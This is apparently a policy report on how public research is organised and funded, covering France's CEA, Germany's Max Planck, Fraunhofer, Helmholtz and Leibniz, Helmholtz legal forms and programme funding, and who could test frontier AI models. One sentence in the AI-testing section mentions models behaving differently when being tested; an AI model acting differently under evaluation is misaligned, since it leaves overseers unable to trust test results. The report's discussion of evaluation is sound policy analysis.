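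The contract lasts five years, but parliament votes the grants annually, so the CEA can promise results for 2025 without knowing what it will receive in 2024. The 2020 research law reduced this problem by setting out a path for future funding, but the main civil grant still fell by €125 million in 2025. New contracts also do not promptly follow old ones. On 28 September 2025, three months before the old contract expired, the administrator-general, Anne-Isabelle Etienvre, wrote that preparation of the next one was just beginning and would have to take account of the budget and new missions from the state.

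The government can also affect the CEA through laws that are not about it. Until the end of 2021, companies that commissioned research from public laboratories could count double the cost when they claimed France's research tax credit. The state then withdrew this advantage, which hurt the CEA's income from industry, and no contract of objectives protected the CEA from the loss.

### Private-law contracts without control of the payroll

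Private-law employment lets the CEA choose its own recruits, appoint them quickly and agree a salary without placing them on a civil-service grade. This would be valuable to an AI body that had to build a team in months. The CEA's low resignation rate suggests that people will stay for interesting work and steady careers, even when pay is tightly controlled.

The CEA's legal status does not give it more money or more posts. The pay limit would be a particular problem for a small body. Under a limit of 1.9%, a hypothetical AI institute with 200 staff earning €70,000 on average could spend about €266,000 a year on all pay increases. Its employment contracts would allow it to raise one researcher's salary from €100,000 to €200,000 to match a company's offer, but doing so would use about 38% of that sum and leave about €166,000 for the other 199 employees.

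Such a limit does less to prevent high starting salaries, because it covers only people already in post. The CEA's experience suggests that the cost comes later, when existing staff ask for the same treatment. A government could avoid much of this by giving scarce specialists a separate pay allowance and by exempting permanent and temporary posts from the ceiling when outside money fully funds them. It could take either step for a civil-service body too.

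## How is public research in Germany divided among organisations?

Max Planck, Fraunhofer, Helmholtz and Leibniz do most of Germany's publicly funded research outside universities, and the country has no single organisation like the CEA. The four differ more in the kind of research they do than in subject. All of them work on AI, for instance, but with different aims and funding sources. Federal ministries also run their own research agencies, which accounts of the German system often leave out. These agencies matter a great deal to a government that wants advice on AI, because a minister can give them orders.

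### Four organisations, four kinds of research

Max Planck does basic research in the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities. It picks an outstanding scientist, makes that person a director and builds a department or an institute around them. Germans call this the Harnack principle, after Adolf von Harnack, the first president of Max Planck's predecessor. Directors choose what to study, and when one retires, Max Planck can close the department and start on something else. It recruits worldwide, and in 2024, 60% of its scientific staff came from abroad, according to *Das deutsche Forschungs- und Innovationssystem* (2026), a chapter of the Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation, the federal government's regular report on research.

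Fraunhofer does applied research, much of it under contract. Companies paid for just under 28% of its €3.1 billion of contract research in 2024, or roughly €860 million, and about 41% was funded through public projects. The companies' share was more than four times what the Helmholtz centres earned from cooperation with business that year, although Fraunhofer's budget is less than 60% of theirs. An institute that depends on customers has a strong reason to do work that is useful to them, but little reason to study risks that nobody will pay it to investigate.

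Helmholtz runs large facilities and works on long-term state goals such as energy supply, health and spaceflight.

Leibniz is the most varied of the four. Its 96 independent institutes include economic research institutes such as ifo in Munich, as well as museums, libraries and data archives. All of them do work that matters beyond their own region. Many provide collections, databases or other services that other researchers rely on and would find hard to replace, though this work wins few prizes.

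| | Max Planck | Fraunhofer | Helmholtz | Leibniz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Basic research led by chosen scientists | Applied research, often under contract | Large facilities and long-term state goals | Research, collections, data and advice |
| Institutes or centres | 85 (2025) | 75 (2025) | 18 | 96 (2024) |
| Budget, 2024 | €2.6 billion | €3.6 billion | €6.2 billion | €2.3 billion |
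| Staff, 2024 | 25,700 | 31,900 | 47,700 | 21,400 |
| Third-party funds, 2024 | 12% | About 69% of contract research | 36% | 28% |
| Joint public grant, 2025 (planned) | €2,276 million | €1,035 million | €4,225 million | €1,448 million |
| Federal–state ratio | 50:50 | 90:10 | 90:10 | 50:50 |

*Gemeinsame institutionelle Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder 2025 (Soll)*, a chart in the same federal report, gives the grants and ratios. Because the ratios differ, Max Planck costs the states €1,138 million and Helmholtz only €423 million, although Max Planck's grant is little more than half the size of Helmholtz's. A federal government that wanted to expand AI research quickly would therefore meet less resistance from state finance ministers if it chose Helmholtz or Fraunhofer.

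The government is also setting up two large research centres, one for chemistry and one for astrophysics, which are listed separately from the four organisations in the federal report.

### Why two levels of government pay

Under the German constitution, the Basic Law, the federal government and the states normally each pay for their own tasks, and universities belong to the states. Joint funding of research therefore needs an exception, which Article 91b provides. It lets the two levels cooperate in supporting science, research and teaching on three conditions:

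- they must make an agreement;
- the case must have importance beyond one region, which means that the work has an effect outside its own state and matters nationally or internationally;
- if the agreement mainly concerns universities, all the states must consent.

The current wording dates from an amendment of December 2014, the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 91b)* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2014). According to a Bundestag (2014) briefing, its supporters wanted the federal government to be able to fund universities directly, and not only research organisations such as the four. Before the amendment, the federal government could fund a laboratory outside a university more easily than one inside it, which helps to explain why Germany has so much research outside universities.

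The federal government and the 16 states make joint decisions in the Joint Science Conference (GWK), whose members are their science and finance ministers. The federal government casts 16 votes as a block and each state casts one, so neither side can outvote the other. The conference dates from an agreement of September 2007 and has been reviewing its procedures after almost 20 years, according to a paper written for Bremen's state government (Rathaus Bremen, 2026). Some decisions must be unanimous. One proposed change, described in a document sent to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landtag NRW), would make clear that an abstention does not block them.

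Once the conference has settled a grant, the states divide their part of it under separate agreements, which set how much the state hosting an institute pays and how much the others share. The states' contributions follow the Königstein key, a formula based on tax revenue and population, so a rich and populous state like Bavaria pays far more than Bremen.

Planned joint funding for research and university teaching came to €18.4 billion in 2025, according to *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder 2025 (Soll in Mio. Euro)*, another chart in the federal report. The four organisations receive just under half of it.

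### The Pact for Research and Innovation

The federal and state governments aim to raise the organisations' basic funding by 3% a year under the Pact for Research and Innovation, which they first agreed in 2005. The current version runs until 2030. The pact also covers the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds research mainly at universities. A 3% rise on the four organisations' 2025 grants would be about €270 million.

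In return, the organisations commit themselves to five goals:

- to keep the science system developing, partly by leaving room for risky research;
- to pass ideas and results on to business and society;
- to work more closely with each other, universities and companies;
- to attract and keep the best people;
- to plan and maintain research infrastructure.

Each organisation's own agreement with the governments turns these goals into specific measures up to 2030. The organisation reports on its progress every year, using indicators, and the governments publish their assessment. The pressure is fairly mild because the same 3% target applies to every organisation, so one that does especially well does not earn a bigger rise.

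The pact's main benefit is easier planning. A research director who expects ten years of steady growth can offer permanent jobs and order equipment that takes years to build. The CEA's contract with the state offers no such assurance of funding. The German increase is still not guaranteed, because the governments only "aim" for it and parliaments must approve the money.

That promise became harder to keep in 2026. The draft federal budget for 2027 gave the research ministry €21.97 billion, an increase of less than 1%, according to the Bundestag's *Forschungsetat für 2027 im Vergleich zum aktuellen Jahr auf gleichem Niveau* (2026). It also required the ministry to find €759 million in savings not assigned to any programme, more than twice as much as the year before. If the research organisations get their 3% increase, the ministry will have to spend less on other programmes.

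On 27 November 2026 the five organisations published a joint appeal, *Keine Innovation ohne Wissenschaft* (Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft, 2026), which asked the governments to keep the increase until 2030 and beyond. They argued, with an obvious interest in the outcome, that the increase affects whether top researchers and companies stay in Germany. Markus Blume, Bavaria's science minister and the chair of the Joint Science Conference, made a similar case. *Bayerns Wissenschaftsminister will Forschungskürzungen stoppen* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026) reported his view that even a frozen budget is in effect a cut. He is right about the arithmetic, because salaries are a large part of research costs. If pay rises by 3% a year, even the full pact increase pays for few additional researchers.

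The ministers were due to discuss the pact on 4 December, together with long-term funding for university teaching. On 3 December, Wiarda (2026) reported in *Wiarda-Newsletter (44/26)* that they were negotiating a package that might run to 2040 and exceed €100 billion. He thought an interim step on the pact was possible, but that the talks could still fail.

### Agencies that work for a ministry

Each federal ministry is responsible for research in its own field, known as *Ressortforschung* (departmental research), and many have agencies to carry it out. These agencies test and license products, help write technical rules and provide the scientific basis for government decisions.

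Two federal agencies are especially relevant to AI. BSI, the federal office for information security, belongs to the interior ministry. It helps protect government networks, certifies the security of products and warns the public about unsafe ones. PTB, the national metrology institute, belongs to the economy ministry. It maintains the units of measurement, keeps Germany's legal time and tests measuring instruments, much as AIST does in Japan.

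The agencies differ from the four organisations mainly in their duty to advise. If the interior minister wants an assessment of a software flaw by Monday, BSI has to produce one. A Max Planck director could refuse the same request, since the constitution protects the freedom of research and the director does not work for the ministry. But an agency's superiors have a large say in what it works on, and outsiders may wonder whether it is as frank in public as in private.

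Employment rules also differ between the agencies and the four organisations. Many agency staff are civil servants, who usually hold their posts for life, and the rest have contracts under the public-sector pay agreement. The federal budget lists the agencies' posts and their grades, so an agency cannot create a well-paid job for a specialist at will. The four organisations employ most of their staff on contracts and have more say over which posts to create.

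Research organisations such as the Helmholtz centres have limited freedom over pay. Many use public-sector pay scales, and a ban on better pay (*Besserstellungsverbot*) stops bodies financed by the federal budget from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. A 2012 law gives the research organisations some exceptions. An ordinary researcher may therefore earn much the same at a government agency as at a Helmholtz centre, and the centre's greater attraction is likely to be the research.

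Agencies carry out serious research, and many open their laboratories to outside scientists. The German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments, evaluates the agencies from time to time.

### Who would test a frontier AI model?

Suppose a developer gives the German government six weeks of access to an unreleased AI model, and the interior ministry wants to know whether the model could help someone attack the power grid.

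BSI would be the natural lead because it already handles confidential information about security flaws and can give the ministry a formal answer. It might run the simulated attacks itself or bring in specialists from CISPA, the Helmholtz centre for information security.

PTB's expertise would help interpret the results. If the model succeeds in 12 of 40 simulated attacks, its observed success rate is 30%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, even if every attempt was independent and the test was well designed. A minister who hears only the 30% figure will overestimate how much the testers know.

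Helmholtz would provide the computing power if the developer handed over the model itself instead of only giving access through its own servers. The Helmholtz centre at Jülich operates JUPITER, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers. Scientists book the machine well in advance, so the government would need to reserve capacity beforehand to get a place within six weeks.

Max Planck would contribute very little within the six weeks. Its researchers might spend years working out why a model behaves differently when it is being tested. No ministry can schedule such a finding, but it could change how everyone tests models afterwards. Fraunhofer would be more useful once a method existed, because it could turn the method into a procedure that companies and inspectors can repeat. It would first have to check for conflicts of interest, since the developer or its customers could be clients.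 Leibniz economists could study how the model would affect employment, which would take longer and require no secret access.

Germany has the necessary skills, but they are spread over at least five organisations with different employers and budgets. A ministry can connect them by using its own agency, making a standing arrangement with an outside research institute or buying a single study. For frontier AI, a standing arrangement seems best, with BSI holding the contract with the developer and a Helmholtz centre keeping a permanent team of researchers. Single contracts would be a poor substitute, because the testers would have to get security clearance and learn the methods again each time.

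### Have the borders blurred?

Critics often say that the four organisations no longer keep to their own kinds of research, and there is some evidence for this. Helmholtz has a fund and innovation laboratories to bring its research closer to the market, which resembles Fraunhofer's role. Fraunhofer's strategic fields include AI and quantum technology, which other organisations also work on. Leibniz covers everything from basic to applied research. The pact may make the organisations more alike, because it sets them all the same five goals, including the transfer of results to business.

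A working group in the coalition talks of March 2025 wanted to dismantle "parallel structures" in education and research, according to its paper on Portal Sozialpolitik (2025), but it did not name the four research organisations. Three foundations have since started an initiative on the structure and funding of German science, with an action plan due in early 2028, as they announced in *Neue Initiative für ein handlungsfähiges Wissenschaftssystem gestartet* (2026). The research organisations promised closer coordination in their November appeal.

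For many years, though, critics usually complained that the organisations were too separate, like pillars standing side by side (*Versäulung*), and governments urged them to cooperate. Joint professorships with universities are one result. Leibniz had 311 in 2015 and 581 in 2024. It is a little unfair to criticise the organisations for overlapping when governments pushed them together for twenty years.

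Defenders of overlap say it brings competition, and it does for people and project money. A young researcher who is unhappy at one organisation can move to another without leaving the country, and a ministry can compare two offers. Overlap brings much less competition for institutional funding, where an organisation's grant can rise even if a weaker group within it loses every contest with its rivals.

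Some duplication in AI testing would be worth paying for. The methods are new, and if two teams test the same model and disagree, the government learns not to rely on either result. But few people can do this work well, and companies want to hire them too. Two good teams would be useful, but five small ones would probably each lack someone they need.

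## What legal forms do the Helmholtz centres have, and who pays for them?

The Helmholtz centres share a funding system but have different legal forms. Eight are limited companies, most of the others are associations or foundations, and one is also a university. Federal and state governments founded the centres one at a time over half a century and never agreed on a plan to merge them.

### From reactor stations to an association

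After the Second World War, the Allies banned German research in nuclear physics, aviation and rocketry. When the bans ended in 1955, West Germany had to build its nuclear laboratories on empty sites, as the historians Dieter Hoffmann and Helmuth Trischler recount in an anniversary volume of the Helmholtz Association. Seven centres for nuclear research and related physics opened between 1956 and 1960, including Karlsruhe, Jülich and the DESY accelerator laboratory in Hamburg.

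Jülich's history shows why the federal government came to pay nearly all the costs. North Rhine-Westphalia founded the centre largely without federal involvement because it wanted a laboratory under its own control. By November 1961 Jülich was close to insolvency, and it avoided a public scandal only by drawing on the next year's budget. At the end of 1967, after long negotiations, the state and federal governments turned it into a jointly owned company and split the cost equally. The federal share rose to 75% in 1970 and 90% in 1972.

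Centres in other fields followed. Baden-Württemberg's cancer research centre, the DKFZ, dates from 1964. In 1968 and 1969, half a dozen aerospace bodies merged under heavy government pressure into what is now DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The federal research ministry had little influence over universities and came to regard the large centres as its own power base.

The centres also continued after their first tasks ended, much as the CEA did. A centre at Geesthacht, near Hamburg, developed a nuclear-powered cargo ship, the *Otto Hahn*, which made its maiden voyage in 1968. By then nobody expected such ships to be profitable. The centre turned to other subjects and is now called Hereon.

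Cooperation between the centres began in 1958, when their administrators set up a joint committee. Pay was an early concern, because rigid public-sector scales made it hard to compete with the nuclear industry for staff. A working group of all the large centres followed in 1970 and took the Helmholtz name in 1995, but it still had no power to make the centres follow a common strategy.

In the late 1990s, reformers considered replacing the separate centres with a holding company. They kept the centres legally independent partly because neither the centres nor the states would have agreed to anything else, according to a 2015 review by the German Science and Humanities Council (Wissenschaftsrat), *Empfehlungen zur Weiterentwicklung der Programmorientierten Förderung der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft*. On 12 September 2001, 15 centres founded the registered association. The council had recommended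 reconsidering their independence after five to eight years, but by 2014 nobody had done so.

Shortly before the association's founding, the national computing laboratory, GMD, moved to Fraunhofer, and Helmholtz gave up its separate research field for information and communication science. It then had no computer science centre until CISPA joined almost two decades later.

### Eighteen centres, five legal forms

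Many centres' official names include their legal form. The table groups all 18 centres by legal form and lists the grants recorded in *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder (institutionelle Förderung)*, a funding table from the federal research ministry (BMFTR).

| Legal form | Centres | Joint public grant, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited company (GmbH) | CISPA (information security); Jülich; GSI (heavy-ion physics); Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin; Helmholtz Munich; Hereon; HZI (infection research); UFZ | €1,505 million |
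| Registered association (e.V.) | DLR; DZNE (brain diseases); Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf | €962 million |
| Foundation under public law | AWI (polar and marine research); DKFZ; GEOMAR (ocean research); GFZ (geosciences) | €581 million |
| Foundation under private law | DESY | €386 million |
| Public corporation | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT); MDC (molecular medicine) | €537 million |

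Twelve of the 18 centres are therefore private-law bodies, and they receive about 72% of the grant. DLR receives more institutional funding than the table shows, because the figures leave out what it gets from the defence ministry.

### Who owns a centre and who appoints its directors?

Jülich is a company owned by the federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia, according to its entry in the Bundestag's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister (2026). *Forschungszentrum Jülich GmbH*, in the research directory becosearch, puts their shares at 90% and 10% respectively. Under German company law, the shareholders appoint and dismiss the managing directors unless the articles give that power to another body, such as a supervisory board. Federal officials sit on Jülich's supervisory body, according to an earlier entry in the Lobbyregister (2024).

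An owner with 90% of the votes has little need for a veto, because it can win an ordinary vote alone and even a change to the articles normally takes only three-quarters of the votes. A veto matters more to the state, which could otherwise be outvoted on every decision about a laboratory on its own territory.

A foundation has no owners, so its statutes must set out who is in charge. At the DKFZ, a board of trustees with federal and state representatives appoints the directors. Statutes of this kind usually give each government a veto over certain decisions, typically those on research policy, large financial commitments and the choice of leading staff. Baden-Württemberg thus has the same veto as the federal government, although it pays a ninth as much.

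DLR is a registered association, so it has members. The German Civil Code lets the members' assembly choose the board, but an association's statutes can give that choice to someone else. This makes the form attractive to governments, which can reserve influence for themselves without holding a majority of the membership.

The Helmholtz Association's statutes, last amended in September 2018 (Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft, 2018), make the centres its members but give governments the decisive appointments. The senate has 23 voting members, including six ministers or ministry representatives and two members of the Bundestag. A committee of the funding governments appoints another 12 from outside the association, drawn from science, business and society, after considering the centres' suggestions. The federal research minister chairs this committee and signs the president's employment contract.

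The Wissenschaftsrat found that politicians had no majority in the senate and no veto, except over the election of the president. This is correct about the senate's votes but understates the governments' influence, because their committee sets the research-policy objectives that the senate has to work within.

The association's president has much less power over the centres. Under the statutes, the president takes part "in suitable form" in choosing a centre's head and attends its supervisory board as a guest. Any centre can leave the association at the end of a year with 12 months' notice.

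### How the 90:10 split works

The federal government pays 90% of each centre's basic grant, and the state where the centre is located pays the other 10%. The federal and state governments introduced this ratio in 1968–69 and fixed it in a framework agreement in 1975.

The DKFZ is a convenient example because its figures match the rule. In 2023 its joint grant was €253.0 million:

- the federal government paid 90%, or €227.7 million;
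- Baden-Württemberg paid 10%, or €25.3 million.

For every euro a state spends on a centre it hosts, the federal government contributes nine, and the state also gets the jobs and tax revenue. In 2023 Saarland paid €4.0 million towards CISPA and the federal government paid €36.4 million.

The ratio also gives states a reason to prefer Helmholtz to Leibniz, where the states together pay half. The Dresden-Rossendorf centre moved from Leibniz to Helmholtz in 2011, and GEOMAR did so in 2012. The Wissenschaftsrat presents these moves as a way of bringing large research facilities under Helmholtz, which is a sound scientific reason, but they also saved the states money. In 2023, the states paid €18.6 million of the €208.2 million the two centres received. At Leibniz's ratio, the states would have paid about €104 million, shared among all of them.

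Actual payments often differ from the 90:10 rule, because the federal figures include special funding. Between 2021 and 2022, GSI's federal money rose by €84.8 million and its state money by only €0.8 million. Jülich's federal share was below 90% in 2023, when it received €435.3 million from the federal government and €54.3 million from North Rhine-Westphalia. A 90:10 split would have been €440.6 million and €49.0 million.

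These grants are also only part of what governments spend on the centres. In its 2024 accounts, Forschungszentrum Jülich recorded €558.8 million in income from federal grants for 2023, about €124 million more than its share of the joint funding. Most of the difference is probably project funding, which does not have to follow the 90:10 rule.

Dismantling old reactors is another cost. In 2015 the Wissenschaftsrat counted 31 nuclear installations at Helmholtz centres that had been shut down and were awaiting or undergoing dismantling. The research ministry's draft budget that year included about €328 million for this work, up from €201 million in 2013. The founders of the first centres had not estimated what it would cost to run and eventually remove the machines they ordered.

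### Does the federal government now pay more than 90%?

Under the Pact for Research and Innovation, the federal government agreed to pay the whole of the 3% annual increase in funding from 2016 to 2020.

If a centre received €100 million in 2015, with €90 million from the federal government and €10 million from its state, five increases of 3% would bring its grant to €115.9 million in 2020. The state would still pay €10 million, and the federal government would pay €105.9 million, or 91.4% of the total.

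The Helmholtz Association's *Budget*, a web page with figures for 2024, still gives this arrangement as the reason for a federal share above 90%. In BMFTR's figures, the share was about 90.8% in 2020 and 90.9% in 2021. It had fallen to 89.9% by 2023, mainly because of DLR, which receives extra money from several states. Without DLR, the federal share was 91.0%.

The federal government no longer seems to pay the whole increase in funding. Outside DLR, joint funding grew by about €356 million between 2020 and 2023, and the states provided €34 million of that, or about a tenth. The comparison is rough because the figures include special payments, but the old 90:10 ratio seems to apply to new money again. If so, the federal share at most centres remains slightly above 90% only because the federal government paid for earlier increases alone.

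### Karlsruhe: one institution with two budgets

In 2009 the University of Karlsruhe merged with the nearby Helmholtz centre, a former nuclear laboratory, to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). The plan came out of the Excellence Initiative, a national competition for university funding. The merger made sense because the university had students and the centre had large equipment and a steady federal grant.

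The merger that formed KIT was difficult because the university belonged to Baden-Württemberg, while the research centre was a company funded mostly by the federal government. It also came five years before the constitutional amendment on university funding. If KIT had put all its money into one account, federal research funds could have paid for teaching, which was the state's responsibility.

Baden-Württemberg solved this with a special law that made KIT a public corporation with two tasks, those of a state university and those of a national research centre. Federal money for the second task went into a separate fund, the *Sondervermögen Großforschung* (special fund for large-scale research). The fund received €349.1 million from the federal government and €33.2 million from the state in 2023. Both governments have representatives on KIT's supervisory board, which elects the president,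 and the academic senate must confirm the choice.

The merger led to years of double administration, because KIT had to assign staff, buildings and equipment to one task or the other. After the constitution changed, a second state law removed much of this separation from 2023. BMFTR still lists the special fund in its planned figures for 2024.

KIT is a useful precedent for a government that wants a state laboratory and a university to share researchers, but a poor one if the government needs to do this quickly. The merger required an act of the state parliament and an agreement with the federal government, and the two halves were still being joined more than a decade later.

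### What can a company do that a foundation cannot?

German law gives a limited company and a public-law foundation different powers. Their federal grant conditions, however, are largely the same.

| | Limited company, such as Jülich | Public-law foundation, such as the DKFZ |
|---|---|---|
| Setting it up | The owners sign articles before a notary | A state passes a law or takes a formal decision |
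| Changing its structure | The owners vote to amend the articles | The trustees amend the statutes within limits that the state sets |
| Orders to directors | The owners can give binding instructions, unless the articles limit this | The trustees have only the powers in the statutes |
| Civil servants | Cannot employ its own | Can employ them if state law allows it |
| Insolvency | Possible | State law can rule it out |
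| Use of the federal grant | Federal grant conditions | Federal grant conditions |

Several of these differences are smaller in practice. A company cannot make a professor a civil servant, but it can appoint one jointly with a university, which then employs the professor. Insolvency is also unlikely for a company owned by governments. Governments rescued Jülich in the 1960s, and today the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin has a claim on public funds for the cost of dismantling its research reactor.

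The federal government has frozen 25% of the Helmholtz centres' operating budgets every year since 2019, according to the Berlin centre's audit report for 2025, RSM Ebner Stolz's *Prüfungsbericht Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2025*. In 2025 it also froze 10% of their investment budgets. The government acted because the centres were carrying too much unspent money into the following year.

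Although the Berlin centre is a company, the freeze still covered about €33 million of its operating money and €3 million of its investment money. The government released the money on 22 July, after the Helmholtz Association had promised that the centres would carry over no more than 7% of their operating money and 60% of their investment money. The 2026 grant came without a freeze.

The same auditors also checked whether the centre had spent its grant properly, whether it had followed the rules for programme funding, and what it paid its managers and staff on special contracts. An ordinary company's auditors would not normally do most of this. The ban on better pay applies whatever a centre's legal form, so a government cannot avoid it by setting up the centre as a company.

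Legal form therefore matters most when governments create, reorganise or merge a centre, and much less in an ordinary year. A company is quicker to set up, because two governments that agree can found one without waiting for a parliament to pass a special law. For a body that tests frontier AI, that could save a year or more. But a company has no official powers of its own. If the body also needed the power to demand access to a developer's model, parliament would have to pass a law anyway, and founding it as a company would save much less time.

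## How does Helmholtz allocate money by programme?

The governments pay each Helmholtz centre separately, but they calculate the payment largely from the research programmes the centre takes part in. Under programme-oriented funding (PoF), outside experts evaluate multi-year programmes, and the governments then allocate institutional money by programme. Many programmes combine teams from several centres. The fourth funding period runs from 2021 to 2027, and the centres are preparing the fifth, for 2028 to 2034.

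### Why the ministries wanted programmes

Before the reform, institutional money mainly kept existing centres going. Critics in the 1990s complained that the centres were too inward-looking. The governments wanted them to stop duplicating each other's research, move into new subjects sooner and compete for public money. They also wanted teams from different centres to work on the same problem.

A 1995 report by Max Syrbe and Uwe Thomas proposed a "research market", in which the more applied centres would compete for project money and institutes would exist only for a limited time. The governments chose a milder reform. Unlike ordinary institutional grants, programmes would have objectives, but they would be larger and usually longer than projects.

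In 2001 the Wissenschaftsrat supported programme funding, partly because it might break down the barriers between Germany's research organisations, according to idw, a German science news service. The centres then needed accounting systems that showed the full cost of each programme. That work lasted until 2003, so the new system started about ten years after the first calls for reform, according to the Wissenschaftsrat's 2015 review.

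### One cycle, from objectives to grants

Each cycle begins with research-policy objectives for Helmholtz's six research fields, which the committee of funding governments issues and the centres help to shape. In *Outlook Towards PoF V*, Heinemann and Engel describe scientists passing ideas through the managers of the centres and research fields to the ministry, which sets objectives for the managers to carry out. For the fifth period, this process took place in 2023 and 2024.

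The two sides negotiate these objectives, so the Wissenschaftsrat thought "target agreement" would be a more honest name than the official German term, *Forschungspolitische Vorgaben*, which suggests instructions. The Wissenschaftsrat also found that the objectives named subjects to expand but hardly ever subjects to cut. The one clear exception in the third period was nuclear fusion, whose budget the governments capped.

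International panels then evaluate the science at each centre. For the fifth period, they visited in the first half of 2025, following the Helmholtz Association's *Panel guidelines*. Each centre sends its panel a report six weeks before the visit. The panel questions the scientists, drafts its evaluation on site and finishes it within two weeks. It grades achievements, originality and international standing separately. Some reviewers visit several centres so that the panels apply the same standards. These reviewers then help the panel chairs combine the results into a report on each programme.

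The centres also have to write the new programmes. Each centre's directors decide how much of its existing staff and equipment to assign to each programme, which the Wissenschaftsrat considered the centres' most important strategic decision in the cycle. Drawing on existing resources also limits change, because a new programme starts mainly with people who already work at the centres. In the second period, the directors had a reason to make these assignments tactically, since the governments had promised some research fields faster growth than others.

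A strategic evaluation then examines the proposed programmes of a whole research field. In *The Strategic Evaluation of the Research Field and their Research Programs*, the Helmholtz Association explains that the chairs of the earlier panels take part, so that someone on the panel has seen the laboratories. The panel checks whether the programmes are set up well and recommends changes. Helmholtz's senate discusses the results and recommends a budget for each programme.

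The funding governments make the final decision. They convert the programme budgets back into a grant for each centre and split the cost at the usual ratio of 90:10. Parliaments still vote on the money every year, so funding is not guaranteed for a programme's full seven years. At least two research fields, Information and Energy, had their strategic evaluations in 2026. The senate and the governments have to settle the budgets before the new programmes start in 2028.

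### What Information plans for 2028 to 2034

Information is the research field closest to AI. Its proposal has three programmes, each with five topics. The table is based on the preliminary agenda for Helmholtz Information's *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), held in Berlin from 16 to 19 June.

| Proposed programme | Centres presenting the topics | Topics closest to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming Information Processing | Jülich 3, KIT 2 | Computing, data and AI infrastructure; AI in science and engineering; trustworthy security technologies |
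| Biological and Artificial Intelligence | Jülich 3, KIT 2 | From natural to artificial neural networks |
| Information-Driven Materials Systems Discovery | KIT 3, Jülich 1, Hereon 1 | None directly, though AI may be among the methods |

Jülich and KIT were due to present 14 of the 15 topics. No one from CISPA, the centre for information security, was due to present any topic, even the one on security technologies. None of the titles mentions testing advanced AI models. A team could still do such testing under a broader topic, but nobody has promised money for it.

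The agenda gave each programme about three hours of presentations and up to an hour for questions. The panel also met several times in private and was to announce its first results at the end of the last day. This is a short discussion for a seven-year plan, although the panel could already draw on the findings of the 2025 evaluation.

Information replaced an earlier research field, Key Technologies, which had the same three centres, Jülich, KIT and Hereon. One of its programmes, on key technologies for the bioeconomy, had a planned cost of about €99 million over the five years of the third period, or roughly €20 million a year. A 2% increase for good reviews would have added about €400,000 a year, enough for perhaps four or five researchers.

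Budget growth can also be misleading. Key Technologies grew far faster than average over the first three periods, but part of the increase came from moving Jülich's supercomputers between two accounting categories. Helmholtz reviews and funds large facilities that mainly serve outside users as a separate category, because a particle accelerator with hundreds of visiting scientists can't close for a year after a bad review. In the third period, such facilities accounted for about €2.1 billion of the €2.4 billion planned for the largest programme, on the structure of matter.

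### How much money do the evaluations move?

Both outside examinations of the system found that the evaluations had moved very little money. In 2005 Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, complained that programme funding had produced no notable shifts between the centres and asked for more competition. Ten years later the Wissenschaftsrat found that reviews still shifted only a small percentage of funding between programmes. After inflation, no centre was due to have less programme money in 2018 than in 2005.

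The total budget for programmes was due to rise by 48% in real terms over those years, from €1.65 billion to €2.45 billion, which made it easier to avoid cuts. The governments also set each research field's budget in advance, so an excellent programme in health could not take money from a weak one in energy. A safeguard limited staff cuts after bad reviews to 5% of a centre's workforce a year, though no centre had needed it by 2015.

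The grades did little to help the senate choose what to cut, because by the third period reviewers almost never used the bottom four grades on the seven-point scale. The scale for 2025 had only five grades, from "outstanding" to "fair", with "very good" in the middle. This may make the grades vary more again, if reviewers are willing to use the lower half.

Helmholtz changed the form of the competition each time:

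- In the first period it let programmes plan for 10% more than the available money. Federal budgets then tightened, every programme took a cut, and the scientists found the experience discouraging.
- In the second it invited separate bids for extra money, which distracted reviewers from the programmes themselves.
- In the third it waited until all the reviews were in and then gave programmes different growth rates.

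Political choices led to larger changes. Fusion's share of the energy budget fell sharply, partly to make room for a new programme on energy storage and networks. Programme funding has therefore helped ministries direct new money more than it has helped reviewers cut funding for weak research.

The reviews may still improve research without moving much money. Some programme leaders told the Wissenschaftsrat that the desire for a good reputation was a stronger incentive than the budget. However, the average centre worked with fewer other centres through shared programmes in the third period (4.9) than in the first (5.6). Each of the three programmes proposed for the Information field includes at least two centres, whereas several programmes in Key Technologies had only one.

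### What the process costs in staff time

The third round of evaluations directly cost Helmholtz's head office about €1.8 million, or 14 cents for every €1,000 of the funding that depended on it. About seven of the office's staff spent most of their time on the reviews in the years they took place. The panels had 432 reviewers, three-quarters of them from abroad, and each received a flat fee of €1,000 per evaluation.

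These figures leave out the work at the ministries and, above all, at the centres, which is probably much larger. Programme proposals grew from about 100 pages each in the first period to about 200 in the third. With 30 programmes in the third period, the centres had to write, agree and check roughly 6,000 pages.

The evaluations have also grown. More than 600 experts took part in just the initial stage of the round that led to the 2021–2027 programmes, according to the Helmholtz Association's *Program-oriented Funding*. Helmholtz Energy's *Strategic Evaluation 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 leading scientists and directors attended the energy field's three-day review that year. If they all stayed for the whole event, it took at least 300 working days, well over one person's working year. If the other five fields sent as many people to similar meetings, all six reviews together could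 take about eight working years, not counting preparation. An organisation of nearly 48,000 people can manage this, but the work falls heavily on senior scientists.

### A seven-year plan in a field that changes within months

Long funding periods suit research that needs expensive equipment and permanent teams, and they give scientists more time to do it between reviews. When the periods lasted five years, preparing the next round took about three years, which is one reason to welcome the Wissenschaftsrat's advice to extend the periods to seven years. Even so, work on the fifth period began in 2023, only two years after the fourth started.

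The protection from politics is also incomplete, since the federal government still froze part of the centres' operating budgets each year until 2025.

AI is a difficult case for this system. Helmholtz completed the evaluation for its current programmes in early 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to idw, the reviewers named information and data science, including more expertise in AI methods, as a central challenge for the whole association. But they could not have known how quickly general-purpose language models would improve, and the programmes they reviewed run until the end of 2027. The plans that Information presented in June 2026 will have to last until the end of 2034.

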